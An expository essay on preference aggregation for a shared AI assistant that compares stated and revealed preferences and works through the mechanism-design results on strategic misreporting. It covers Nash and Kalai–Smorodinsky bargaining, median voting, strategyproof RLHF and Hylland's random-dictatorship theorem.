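# Revealed versus stated preferences as a defense against strategic reporting in AI alignment

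## Why parties to an agreement about AI behavior may misreport what they want

A stated preference is what a person or group says it wants, in numbers, ratings or words. A revealed preference is what its choices imply it wants, given the options it had. Economists have long known that the two can differ. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. It describes stated preferences as reflecting ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers, and revealed preferences as those shown in behavior under real constraints and trade-offs.

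The distinction matters for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, because many people share the same few systems and want different behavior from them. Someone has to combine their wishes into one policy. If that policy is calculated from what each party reports, a party can gain by reporting something false. This is called strategic misreporting, and it includes both false statements and choices a party wouldn't normally make, if the aim is to shift the collective outcome in its favor. One proposed defense is to replace numerical reports with rankings, choices that require giving something up, or past behavior.

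### Two groups and one assistant

Suppose groups A and B plan to share an AI assistant and must agree on x, the share of borderline requests it answers. A request is borderline if refusing it might prevent harm but might equally obstruct someone with a legitimate purpose, such as a novelist who needs a violent scene. A wants x to be high and B wants it to be low. If they fail to agree, neither gets the assistant.

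People disagree about whether AI models should have guardrails. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed the answers of 1,500 crowdworkers in 75 countries who described in their own words how an AI model should behave. About 11% mentioned guardrails. Of those, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them, and the rest had mixed feelings. Some respondents complained of censorship and "watered down" answers, and one said a model had refused to help rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. The survey is evidence of the disagreement but a poor guide to its size, because respondents wrote whatever came to mind first and most never mentioned guardrails.

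A party's disagreement point is what it gets if the parties don't reach an agreement. For A and B, that is having no assistant. Over some range of x, both groups prefer having the assistant to not having it, so both benefit from agreeing, but their interests conflict over where in that range to settle.

The best-known rule for picking a point in the range comes from the mathematician John Nash. The Nash solution is the x that maximizes the product of the parties' gains in utility over their disagreement points. Nash proposed the rule for two parties, and later work extended it to more, as *Fairness-Aware Meta-Learning via Nash Bargaining* (2024) recounts. Because a product is small when one of its factors is close to zero, the rule tends to avoid agreements that leave one group barely better off than with no deal. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents it alongside two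 alternatives, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and the egalitarian solution, which maximizes the smallest gain.

There is some evidence that ordinary people find the Nash solution fair. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked online participants to choose the best compromise among three health-care proposals, each of which brought different benefits to three groups. When the Nash product and a plain sum of utilities favored different proposals, participants strongly preferred the one with the larger Nash product. The study does not address strategic manipulation. Its participants were told how much each group would benefit, whereas the operator of a shared assistant must get that information from A and B.

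### Numbers, rankings and strength of preference

These numbers are cardinal utilities, assigned to outcomes so that the differences between them show how strongly a party prefers one outcome to another. Group A's utilities might show, for instance, that it cares a great deal about moving from no borderline answers to half of them, and much less about moving from half to all. An ordinal preference only ranks the outcomes. It would show that A prefers all to half and half to none, but not the strength of each preference, which the Nash solution requires.

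*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) lists, among the axioms behind the Nash solution, that rescaling one party's utilities does not change the outcome. If A multiplies all its numbers by ten, including the number for no agreement, x stays the same, so A gains nothing from this kind of exaggeration. The outcome does depend on the shape of the utilities, meaning how quickly a party's utility rises or falls as x changes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* has the standard illustration, in which two parties divide a pie, and a party that gets much of its utility from the first slices and little from later ones ends up with the smaller share. Each group knows the shape of its own utilities best, and the rule takes that shape from the group's report, which gives the group a motive to misreport it.

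A rule is strategyproof if no party can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. This condition is demanding because truth-telling has to be a best reply to false reports as well as honest ones. Under such a rule, B, for example, never needs to guess what A will claim before deciding what to report.

Few developers negotiate openly over a number like x. Most rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the bargaining is harder to see. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe the basic version in three steps:

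1. Labelers, the people who supply the feedback, see pairs of model outputs and pick the one they prefer in each pair.
2. Developers fit a reward model to these picks. It assigns every output a numerical score.
3. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that score well.

If A and B supplied the labelers, the value of x would result from how often each group's labelers preferred an answer to a refusal, rather than from anyone's proposal.

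To get from picks to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Let x and y be any two options, whether two settings of the shared assistant or two outputs on a labeler's screen. A person whose utilities are u picks x over y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

A person who values two options equally picks either with probability one half. As the gap between the utilities grows, the person picks the better option more consistently, at a rate set by the parameter β. A single comparison therefore shows almost nothing about how strongly someone prefers an option, because that appears only in how reliably they give the same answer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that if one person repeated each comparison many times, the answers would be enough to recover that person's utilities, up to an added constant. In practice a labeler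 may contribute very few comparisons, and RLHF fits one Bradley–Terry model to everybody's answers, as if a single "mythical user" had given them all.

The formula treats a surprising answer as random error, so it doesn't account for labelers who pick the worse output on purpose, as some have reason to do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of labelers who systematically misreport to amplify particular biases and reinforce narratives that suit their views. The paper applies the general definition of strategyproofness to RLHF, calling a method strategyproof if every labeler does at least as well, on average, by answering from their true preferences as by answering from any others, whatever data the other labelers supply. The temptation to misreport depends on the labeler's stake in the model. A contractor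 who never uses the finished model has little to gain from steering it, while members of A and B will live with the result.

### Learning what a party wants without asking it

The idea of going around a party's statements appears in a short post on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI safety. Armstrong (2014), in *Lying in negotiations*, argues that under any bargaining solution a liar who knows an honest opponent's utilities can obtain whichever of the rule's possible outcomes the liar likes best. He then considers four remedies:

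- Use only bargaining rules that are difficult to exploit. Armstrong calls this "the counsel of despair", because it gives up most of the gains from trade.
- Find out the opponent's true utility by inspecting its code, its history and its reactions. A party could also refuse to deal with anyone who makes this hard, or offer them only trades that a liar cannot exploit.
- Hide one's own utility, so that a liar does not know which lie would work.
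- Deal with many partners at once, since one false utility is unlikely to exploit all of them.

Inspecting code, history and reactions is the remedy that replaces stated preferences with revealed ones. Armstrong gives it little more than a sentence, without a procedure or a test, and concludes that there seems to be no principled way to get rid of liars. The three kinds of evidence also differ in how well they suit the case of A and B. Groups of people have no code. If the groups sent AI agents to bargain for them, the operator could look at the agents' code, though a trained neural network does not contain a readable list of its values. History and reactions are available for both people and machines, but the party being inspected produces them.

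Other alignment research usually assumes that behavior shows what someone values, rather than proposing it as a remedy for misreporting. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), AI researchers have largely adopted this assumption without considering alternatives. The paper questions whether preferences are an adequate stand-in for human values at all. Strategic behavior is a further difficulty, and it affects the possible replacements for stated numbers in different ways, so three of them need separate treatment.

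A and B could each rank a handful of values of x from best to worst. A ranking doesn't record how strongly they prefer one value to another, so neither can exaggerate that strength. But it is still a statement, and a false ranking is as easy to write as a true one. The comparisons in RLHF belong in this category. A labeler's click on an output resembles a choice, but the labeler usually receives neither output and gives up nothing by picking the wrong one.

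*Choices that require a sacrifice.* The operator could require each group to give something up for the x it wants, such as money or its say over another feature of the assistant. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda on cooperation among people and machines, discusses costly signals, which are actions that reveal information because they are too costly to fake. Its example is a good grade in a hard course, which is evidence of aptitude. Similarly, if B gives something up for a low x, that is some evidence that B cares about it, and the evidence is stronger the more B gives up.

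The operator could infer what members of B want from how they used earlier assistants, for example whether they turned on strict filters when they had the option, or how often they rephrased a request after a refusal. In machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its behavior. Dafoe and colleagues describe this research as learning from an agent that is "oblivious or indifferent to the learner". That description stops fitting A and B once they know that their records will help set x, and people act differently when they know that someone is watching.

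### Lying and not finding the words

Suppose B reports that the assistant would be nearly worthless to B if the assistant answered more than a small fraction of borderline requests. The report might be a bargaining move, or it might be an honest attempt by people who have never before had to say how much worse one refusal policy is than another. Dafoe and colleagues write that parties with conflicting interests have incentives to misrepresent their preferences, but that people are probably also unable to express their preferences about broad matters completely and may not have adequate conscious access to them.

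People often fail to put their preferences into words even when they have no reason to lie. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveler who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an extremely long layover. The traveler was sincere but left out a condition that mattered. In their experiment, subjects could earn money by writing good instructions, yet an AI agent that saw only their earlier choices predicted their later ones slightly better than an agent that read their instructions. People who use the same word may also want different things. Almost half of the respondents in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's data asked for truthfulness, but some meant claims with sources, some expert opinion, and others a willingness to voice unpopular views.

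Preventing lies may not help people who misjudge what they want or can't describe it. Under a strategyproof rule, B has no reason to mislead anyone, but if B has misjudged its own utilities, the operator will still compute x from wrong numbers. Likewise, helping people explain themselves may not prevent lies. Respondents in the same data often used free-text answers to distinguish between what an AI should do "by default" and what it should do on request, which a choice between two outputs cannot express. A liar can use the extra room just as well. Past choices spare people from describing what they want, which is the advantage that Ellis and Huang measured, but their subjects had no opponent to outmaneuver. Against someone who wants to mislead, a record of choices helps only to the extent that a false record would have been hard to create, or that the choices were made before anyone knew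 they would count.

Honest mistakes and strategic misreports also affect the data differently. People can overstate or understate their own utilities by mistake, so the errors of many people will partly cancel unless they all err in the same direction. Strategic reports are biased toward the reporter's interests, and collecting more of them from the same group does not remove the bias. An operator with only one report from B cannot use this difference to tell which problem is present.

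Conitzer and colleagues raise a further doubt, which applies to choices as much as to statements. Methods for eliciting preferences often assume that each person has well-defined, consistent preferences and reports them with random noise. People may instead become indecisive, particularly when their answers have moral consequences. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values behind such answers are real, and whether someone could abuse the power to correct for behavioral effects to remove inconvenient feedback. With the shared assistant, for example, if the operator may overrule B's stated wishes based on B's behavior, A has an incentive to argue that the behavior shows B would not much mind a high x.

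## How stated utilities are misreported in bargaining and averaging

Suppose group A's utility from the shared assistant is u_A = √x, where x is again the share of borderline requests the assistant answers, and group B's is u_B = 1 − x. A gains less from each additional request answered, while B loses the same amount each time. If the groups don't agree, both get zero utility. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, uses the same two functions for the European Union and a candidate country negotiating over a tariff rate, so his calculations apply here.

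### A lie about curvature

The Nash solution maximizes the product √x · (1 − x), which peaks at x = 1/3, giving A a utility of about 0.58 and B about 0.67. If A instead reports its utility as x, the operator maximizes x(1 − x) and gets x = 1/2. A's true utility rises to about 0.71 and B's falls to 0.50.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each group the same fraction of its largest possible gain. That gain is 1 for both groups, so their utilities must be equal, and the operator chooses the x at which √x = 1 − x, which is about 0.38. After A's false claim, the condition becomes x = 1 − x, and the answer is again 1/2. The lie moves this solution less than it moves the Nash solution, whose honest outcome was worse for A.

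A lies only about the curvature of its utility, which in bargaining theory describes a party's attitude to risk. A prefers more answered requests to fewer under both √x and x, and B knew that from the start. With the utility √x, A values a certain x of 1/4 the same as a coin toss between answering every borderline request and answering none, since √(1/4) = 1/2. By claiming the utility x, A says that only a certain 1/2 would be as good as the toss. An operator who watched A rank values of x would find nothing to contradict that claim.

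The claim works because the Nash solution depends on proportional gains. As x rises, the product keeps growing for as long as A's utility rises by a larger percentage than B's falls. With √x, A's utility grows at a proportional rate of 1/(2x). With x, the rate is 1/x, twice as high, so the product peaks later. Among concave functions that start at zero (a function is concave if each further step adds no more than the step before), none has a higher proportional rate than 1/x. Claiming x therefore gets A the highest outcome that any concave claim could, whatever B reports. Kıbrıs tabulates the Nash outcome for each pair of claims, here with x in place of the tariff:

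| | B claims 1 − x | B claims √(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| **A claims x** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **A claims √x** | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A does better in the top row in both columns, and B, which wants a low x, does better in the left column in both rows. A strategy is called dominant if it is best whatever the other side does. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) shows more generally that when two parties divide a single good under the Nash solution, each party's dominant strategy is to claim the least concave utility that the rules allow. *Concavifiability and constructions of concave utility functions* (Kannai, 1977) shows the same for several goods when everyone knows how each party ranks the possible bundles. With one good, the least concave claim is a straight line, and if both parties claim one, they split the good equally.

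If A and B had equally curved utilities, the honest outcome would also be 1/2 and their lies would cancel. They don't cancel here because B's true utility is already a straight line, so B can't flatten it further. Gómez (2003) concludes in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* that this kind of misreporting generally favors the more risk-averse party, which can flatten its reported utility the most.

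Because the linear claim is dominant, A can use it without knowing anything about B, which weakens Armstrong's remedy of hiding one's own utility. Lies can also be easy to find when the parties divide items they cannot split. A lie is an obvious manipulation if its best possible result beats honesty's best, or its worst possible result beats honesty's worst, so a person can spot it without guessing what others will report. *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (2022) proves that every mechanism that always maximizes the Nash product of the reported values is open to such lies.

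Removing curvature from the reports would not be enough to prevent misreporting either. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) considers parties who can only report each object as worth 1 or 0, so they can't exaggerate how strongly they want it. The Nash solution still isn't strategyproof. In the paper's counterexample, one party raises its true utility from 1/2 to 11/20 by misreporting which objects it wants.

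### How much harm the lies do

When there are several goods to divide and each party's ranking is private, the parties can lie about what they want as well as how strongly they want it. There is no longer one report that is best for a party whatever the other reports. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) studied this game with two parties, each free to report any concave, increasing utility. He looked for equilibria, where neither party could gain by changing only its own report. Under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, he found that the equilibrium outcomes include every allocation that a competitive market would produce if both parties had equal budgets and followed their true preferences.

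Two parties who misreport their utilities can still reach the division a market would produce. Suppose A and B have to divide 100 hours of fast computing time and 100 hours of technical support, and B reports that it values an hour of either equally. The Nash solution always gives a party at least half of the utility it reported for receiving everything, so B will get at least 100 hours in total. A can therefore get any mix of 100 hours, and will aim for the one it likes best. If A also reports that it values the two kinds of hour equally, B can do the same. When A's favorite mix is 70 hours of computing and 30 of support, and B's is the reverse, both can get what they want. Many other divisions would satisfy these reports equally well, so Sobel's game also lets the parties say how to break ties. Although neither party reported its real tastes, each has in effect chosen from a fixed budget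 at a common price, and no trade could now make both better off.

Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extended the analysis to more than two parties and to public goods, which everyone consumes in the same amount. A shared refusal policy is more like a public good than like computing hours, since the same x applies to both A and B. In his model the parties produce the public good out of a private one, such as money, and bargain over how much to make and who pays. When they report linear utilities in equilibrium, the result is a Lindahl allocation, where each party pays its own price per unit, at prices that lead everyone to want the same quantity. This too is efficient for the parties' true utilities.

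These results are the best argument that misreporting can do less harm than it seems to, but they rest on several assumptions. The parties must reach an equilibrium in which they claim linear utilities, and Gómez notes that Sobel gave a natural example of an equilibrium in which they claim nonlinear ones. Kıbrıs suggests that a planner could publish the result, so that the parties know which equilibrium to aim for, or could accept only linear reports. His result also requires the parties to prefer any bundle with some of every good to any bundle that lacks one. Without that condition, he constructs a public-good economy in which two parties' linear lies lead to an inefficient outcome, though it uses a strange bargaining rule that shifts the whole decision from one party to the other when a reported number passes 2/7.

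Efficiency is also a weak requirement when interests are directly opposed. Every x from 0 to 1 is efficient for A and B, because any change helps one group and hurts the other. The outcome was therefore still efficient after A lied about curvature, even though the lie reduced B's utility by a quarter.

*Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta, 2016) studies a mechanism in which participants report how much they value divisible goods, and the goods are divided to maximize the Nash product of the reported utilities. It measures the harm from lying by comparing the geometric mean of true utilities in the worst equilibrium with the highest mean possible. If the goods can replace one another, like two brands of cola, lying reduces the mean by at most a factor of 2, and in some cases by a factor of at least 1.44. If the goods are useless without each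 other, like left and right shoes, the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of participants. By the same measure, A's lie reduces the mean from 0.62 to 0.59, about 4%.

The size of the loss also depends on the mechanism. Brânzei and colleagues analyzed an older one, the Trading Post, in which participants divide a budget among the goods without reporting anything, and receive a share of each good in proportion to what they spent on it. The loss stays within a factor of 2 for all concave utilities, and can be made arbitrarily small for goods like shoes. One reason is that participants can influence the price of a good only by spending on it.

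All of these models restrict the parties to concave utilities, as if they were known to be risk-averse. Gómez argues that this makes sense if an arbitrator sets the terms, but that parties who are willing to lie have no reason of their own to claim only risk-averse utilities. He drops the restriction for two parties with known rankings. If they report so greedily that their reports no longer form a well-behaved bargaining problem, a coin toss decides which of them gets everything. His worked example is equivalent to that of A and B, and it has many equilibria, with x anywhere from 1/4 to 1/2. The party that commits first has the advantage. B could claim the risk-loving utility 1 − √x, and the Nash solution would then give an honest A only x = 1/4. A could do no better by lying in return, because its best alternative is the coin toss, which is worth the same to it.

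### Claiming that a deal is worse than no deal

Armstrong's general result in *Lying in negotiations* is that a liar can choose freely among the bargaining rule's possible outcomes. Given the honest party's report, he calls an outcome admissible if some utility function for the other party would make the rule select it. The liar claims a utility function that leads to the outcome it wants.

This short proof is correct, but how much the result matters depends on how many outcomes are admissible, and therefore on which claims the operator would accept. Suppose the operator insists that A's claimed utility be concave, increase with x, and equal the no-agreement utility at x = 0. If B is honest, the Nash solution can then yield any x above 0 and up to 1/2. A prefers 1/2, which it gets with the linear claim. Crawford and Varian's result is a special case of Armstrong's. The damage is limited in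 this case because each party is guaranteed at least half of the largest utility it reported. Gómez credits Sobel with discovering this property's importance for these games.

The liar in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) escapes the limit with a different kind of lie. It picks a target and declares every other outcome worse than no agreement, so that the target is the only outcome both sides appear to accept. A can come close to this with a claim that sounds reasonable. Suppose A says that any x below 0.8 would be worse than having no assistant, and reports the utility x − 0.8. The operator maximizes (x − 0.8)(1 − x) and gets x = 0.9, which leaves B with a utility of 0.1. B still gets half of its maximum utility, but that maximum now covers only the values of x that A claims to accept. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also gives x = 0.9.

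Unlike the lie about curvature, this one misstates A's ranking, because it places "no assistant" above many values of x that A actually prefers. A party could therefore tell the same lie in a ranking if "no assistant" were one of the options. Armstrong concludes that fixing the disagreement point from outside would not help. The operator can decide what happens if talks fail, but only A knows how bad that would be for A. Some independent evidence would help, such as evidence that A has no other assistant to turn to.

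Unlike the linear claim, this lie can also prevent an agreement. If B replies that any x above 0.2 would be worse than nothing, no value of x is acceptable to both groups on their stated utilities, and neither gets an assistant. Armstrong expects this to be the standard outcome when both sides lie like this. The lie also requires A to know roughly what B would accept. If B really would rather have no assistant than one with an x above 0.7, A's claim ends the negotiation even though B was honest.

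### Random dictators

Armstrong suggests that the only strategyproof bargaining rules seem to be variants of the random dictator, in which a lottery picks one party to decide everything. No party has a reason to misstate what it wants, because its report is used only if it is picked, and then that report decides the outcome.

Part of the reasoning comes from an earlier post, *In the Pareto world liars prosper*, which shows that lying must sometimes pay under any rule that is efficient and treats the parties symmetrically. It compares two situations, writing the utilities of X and Y as pairs. In the first, the options are (0.95, 0.95), (1, 0), (0, 1) and some inferior ones, and the operator must choose (0.95, 0.95) under such a rule. In the second, the best symmetric outcome is (0.55, 0.55). Y can lie in the first situation and X in the second so that the operator receives the same reports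 in both. Since the rule depends only on the reports, the operator must then choose the same outcome in both. The possible outcomes fall on two line segments, one where Y gains by lying and one where X does. For example, if the rule equalizes the reported utilities, Y's true utility rises from 0.95 to about 0.97, while X's falls from 0.95 to about 0.61.

The proof shows that a group can gain by lying in some situation. It doesn't show that every rule under which lying never helps is a random dictator, which Armstrong claims but doesn't prove. In one counterexample, an operator proposes x = 1/2 and lets each group accept or refuse. Neither group can gain by answering falsely, and no lottery is involved. Armstrong's claim may still hold for rules that use only utilities and ignore what the outcomes are, which is how bargaining theory usually defines a rule.

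Another exception is a mechanism that Brânzei and colleagues credit to earlier work by Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel. It is truthful for dividing goods, and it guarantees each participant at least 1/2.718 (about 37%) of the value they would get in the market equilibrium. To stay truthful, it leaves some of the goods unallocated. The operator of a shared assistant who imitated it would have to withhold something both groups want, such as access on certain days. But Armstrong's suggestion does hold in some settings. Brânzei and colleagues also cite a proof that in the standard model of cutting a cake, where a protocol queries the parties about the value of pieces, the only strategyproof methods are dictatorships, even for two people.

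Where a random dictator is available, it can give worse results than bargaining, even when one group lies. It would set x to 1 or 0 with equal probability, giving each group an expected utility of 0.5. Under the Nash solution, when A falsely reports a linear utility, B also gets 0.5 and A gets 0.71. This lottery would therefore protect B from a lie about curvature without making B better off, and it would make A worse off. B has reason to prefer the lottery only if it expects the more drastic kind of lie, which would leave B with 0.1.

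### Averaged ratings

Developers seldom put ratings of a model's outputs through a bargaining rule. Averaging them is simpler, but it is easy to manipulate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three evaluators rate a response from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and suspects the other two will each give it a 6. If she is honest, the mean is 5. If she gives it a 0, the mean falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 she considers right. If the median were used instead, her exaggeration would not change the result, because the middle rating is 6 either way.

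The same reasoning works for any number of evaluators. An evaluator whose honest rating is below the median can lower her rating as far as she likes without changing the median. She can affect the median only by giving a rating above it, and that could only push the median up, away from what she wants.

An operator could apply either method directly to x. Suppose 60 members of A want x to be 0.8 and 40 members of B want 0.2. The honest mean is 0.56. B's members have a reason to say 0 and A's members have a reason to say 1. Once everybody does, the mean is 0.6, which is just A's share of the votes and would be the same if A's members had wanted 0.7. The median is 0.8, and nobody gains by exaggerating. But B's members have no influence on it, however strongly they object, and strategyproof rules generally have to ignore strength of preference in this way.

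According to Conitzer and colleagues, the median protects against misreporting as long as an evaluator's only goal is to bring the median rating closer to her own true rating. But she may care more about which output the developer uses. Suppose she rates output P at 6 and output Q at 5, while the other two evaluators rate P at 2 and 9, and Q at 7 and 8. The medians are 6 for P and 7 for Q, so Q wins. If she raises her rating of P to 9, its median becomes 9 and P wins. The median of P is now further from her true rating, but the developer uses the output she prefers.

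The protection also depends on there being a single dimension. On a line, an outcome someone dislikes is either too high or too low for them, and they can't pull the median in the right direction by exaggerating. Most decisions about an assistant have more than one dimension. Suppose three people vote on x and also on how heavily the assistant should warn users about sensitive answers, from 0 to 1, and the operator takes the median of each. One voter ideally wants x = 0.2 with light warnings of 0.2, but if x is going to be high she wants heavy warnings of about 0.7. The other two vote for 0.8 and 0.9 on x, so the median will be 0.8 whether or not she votes for 0.2. On warnings they vote for 0.1 and 0.9, so any vote she casts between those becomes the median. Voting honestly for her ideal policy would give her light warnings and a high x, a combination she dislikes, so she does better by voting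 for warnings of 0.7. If her wishes about warnings didn't depend on x, she could safely vote honestly on both. Language models have many features that interact this way, which complicates attempts to build RLHF on medians.

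## What rankings remove from the scope for lying, and what they leave

An operator who asks groups A and B only to rank the possible values of x can no longer calculate the Nash solution, which requires the strength of their preferences. This is not a real loss if the rule never uses chance, because a short proof shows that such a rule cannot use preference strength while keeping both groups honest.

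Suppose a rule selects one outcome when A reports the utility √x and a different one when A reports x, while B's report stays the same. Both reports rank the outcomes identically, so A prefers the same one of the two outcomes whichever report is true. A will always send the report that produces that outcome, even when the report is false. A strategyproof rule must therefore select the same outcome for every report that implies the same ranking. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) gives this argument in a footnote, for parties who are never indifferent between two outcomes. No adjustment to the Nash formula could have stopped A from lying about curvature, since any rule without lotteries that responds to curvature will reward some lie about it.

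Everyone already knows that group A prefers a higher x and group B a lower one, so the operator learns nothing new from their rankings. A rule that used only those rankings would have to fix x in advance, perhaps at 1/2. The groups couldn't gain by lying, but they would also have no influence over x. The only private information a ranking could still contain is where "no assistant" belongs, and the groups can lie about that. Rankings are more useful when many people have different favorites, or when the options don't lie along a single line.

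The economist Kenneth Arrow had a more practical reason to distrust reports of intensity. According to *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2020), Arrow thought that a simple experiment could show which of two options a citizen prefers, by offering both and seeing which one the citizen takes. But he argued that there is no reliable way to find out how strong the preference is.

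### Lotteries and two meanings of "ordinal"

A rule that uses lotteries can respond to how strongly people hold their preferences without giving anyone a reason to lie, because people with the same ranking may disagree about which of two lotteries is better. Suppose someone ranks three refusal policies a, b and c in that order, with utility 1 for a, θ for b and 0 for c, where θ is between 0 and 1. In an example from Ehlers and colleagues, the rule in effect offers her two lotteries. The first selects a, b and c with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and is worth 1/4 + θ/4 to her. The second selects b with probability 3/4 and c with probability 1/4, and is worth 3θ/4. She prefers the second lottery if θ is above 1/2, and the rule gives her that lottery if she reports such a θ, so she has no reason to lie.

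A further example replaces the two lotteries with a continuous range. If she reports θ, the rule selects

- a with probability 1/2 − θ²/4,
- b with probability θ/2,
- c with probability 1/2 − θ/2 + θ²/4.

If she reports some other value θ′, her expected utility falls by (θ − θ′)²/4, so any lie leaves her worse off. For example, if her true θ is 0.8, her expected utility is 0.66 when she reports it honestly and 0.57 when she reports 0.2.

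Whether such a rule counts as ordinal depends on the definition, and Ehlers and colleagues use two:

- A rule is *strongly ordinal* if any two reports with the same ranking of the options lead to the same lottery. It ignores intensity completely.
- A rule is *vNM-ordinal* (after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who developed expected utility theory) if two reports lead to the same lottery whenever one is just a rescaled version of the other. Rescaling means multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, adding the same amount to all of them, or both. It changes the size of the numbers but not θ, so a vNM-ordinal rule can still use θ.

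How much a strategyproof rule can use preference intensity depends on how smoothly its lotteries vary with the reports. The continuity conditions in this table apply only to changes to the reports that don't alter the ranking.

| Condition added to strategyproofness | What the rule must then be |
|---|---|
| None | vNM-ordinal for almost all reports |
| Continuity: a small enough change in a report changes the lottery only slightly | vNM-ordinal for all reports |
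| Uniform continuity: the same standard of "small enough" works for every report | Strongly ordinal |

Without a continuity condition, the exceptions are people who are indifferent between two lotteries, such as someone with a θ of exactly 1/2 in the two-lottery example. She has no reason to lie whichever lottery she gets, so the rule can choose between them based on the size of the numbers she reports.

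*Ordinality in Random Allocation* (Heo and Manjunath, 2025) explains the argument for strong ordinality. If two reports have the same ranking but different values of θ, multiplying every utility in both by one-millionth brings all the numbers close to zero, and so brings the reports close to each other. Uniform continuity then requires nearly the same lottery for both. Because the rule is vNM-ordinal, the scaling doesn't change either report's lottery, so the original reports must also lead to nearly the same lottery. Since the multiplier can be as small as one likes, the two lotteries must be exactly the same.

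Uniform continuity is a strong condition. Carroll (2018), in *On mechanisms eliciting ordinal preferences*, notes that if it also applied to changes of ranking, the rule would have to produce the same lottery whatever anyone reported. Ehlers and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that small mistakes in a report shouldn't change the outcome much. But the rule with a continuous range of lotteries violates it only because people may report utilities that are all close to zero. If the operator first rescaled every report to run from 0 to 1, the lottery would vary smoothly with θ, and the rule would still be truthful. Heo and Manjunath, who study the allocation of objects by lottery, require continuity only for rescaled utilities. They too conclude that a strategyproof rule must be ordinal, but they also have to assume efficiency and that nobody can change what others get without changing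 what they get themselves. Their proof covers only three people.

With two options, none of these conditions is necessary. Everyone wants their favorite to have the highest possible probability, so a truthful rule can't use the intensity of preferences even if it uses lotteries.

### Hylland's theorem

Using intensity in this way has a drawback. In the example with a continuous range of lotteries, the person's favorite, option a, never wins with a probability above 1/2. Someone who cares about almost nothing but a gets the worst option nearly half the time. An operator would probably want at least unanimity, meaning that an option wins for certain if it is everyone's favorite.

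Suppose there are at least three options, and each person has a single favorite but may otherwise have any utilities. Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that a rule is then strategyproof and unanimous if and only if it is a random dictatorship, where each person's chance of becoming the dictator doesn't depend on anyone's report. His paper remained unpublished, but *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2007) gives a simpler proof.

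The proof starts with two people, one whose favorite is a and another whose favorite is b. If the second person also named a, unanimity would make a win for certain. Suppose the second person likes a almost as much as b, and everything else much less. They will then name a unless honesty leads to a lottery that is about as good as a certain win for a. Such a lottery must put almost all of the probability on a and b, which leaves almost none for a compromise option c. Dutta and colleagues then show that the division of probability between the two people's favorites must always be the same, whatever those favorites are, and that c can never win, even when both people like it almost as much as their favorites.

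A random dictatorship counts only first choices, so it ignores the rest of each ranking as well as how strongly people hold their preferences. Dutta and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 people and 1,001 options. Each person has a different favorite, but they all share the same second choice, which the rule never selects.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, had already studied rules that take only rankings as input and may use lotteries. Any strategyproof rule of this type is a random mixture of simpler rules, each of which either lets only one person affect the outcome or restricts the outcome to a fixed pair of options. Once unanimity is also required, random dictatorships are again the only rules left. Hylland showed that letting people also report intensities doesn't make any better rule possible.

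His theorem also proves, under its own conditions, Armstrong's suggestion that only random dictators are strategyproof. The exception described earlier, in which the operator proposes x = 1/2 and each group accepts or refuses, isn't unanimous, because the groups couldn't get x = 0.8 even if both wanted it.

Changing the theorem's other conditions makes some difference. If people may have several joint favorites, the only reasonable strategyproof rules are "weak" random dictatorships, according to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015). Dutta and colleagues find that if people can't perceive utility differences below a certain size, other rules become possible, but these approach random dictatorships as that size shrinks. The assumption that people may have any utilities matters more. It usually fails when people are choosing a single number like x,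 because someone whose ideal is 0.2 will prefer 0.5 to 0.9. The median can therefore be both unanimous and strategyproof.

An operator who asks for rankings therefore loses little information that a strategyproof rule could have used. If the rule doesn't use lotteries, the operator loses none. If it does, knowing the intensity of people's preferences helps mainly when the rule may sometimes pass over a unanimous favorite, or when the operator knows in advance that no one has certain utility functions. People may still be much worse off under a rule that ignores intensity, but that results largely from requiring strategyproofness, and asking for numbers would not avoid it.

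### When it is worth asking for more than a ranking

Carroll shows that asking only for rankings can leave the operator worse off, even if the operator's aims depend only on rankings. His simplest example has one person and four outcomes, and the operator can toss a coin either between a and d or between b and c.

- If the person's ranking is a, d, b, c, the operator wants to use the toss between a and d.
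- If it is b, c, a, d, the operator wants the toss between b and c.
- If it is a, b, c, d, either toss is acceptable.

The operator can achieve all of this by letting the person choose a toss. Asking for a ranking doesn't work, because the operator must then decide in advance which toss to give anyone who reports the ranking a, b, c, d. Some people with that ranking will prefer the other toss and report a false ranking to get it.

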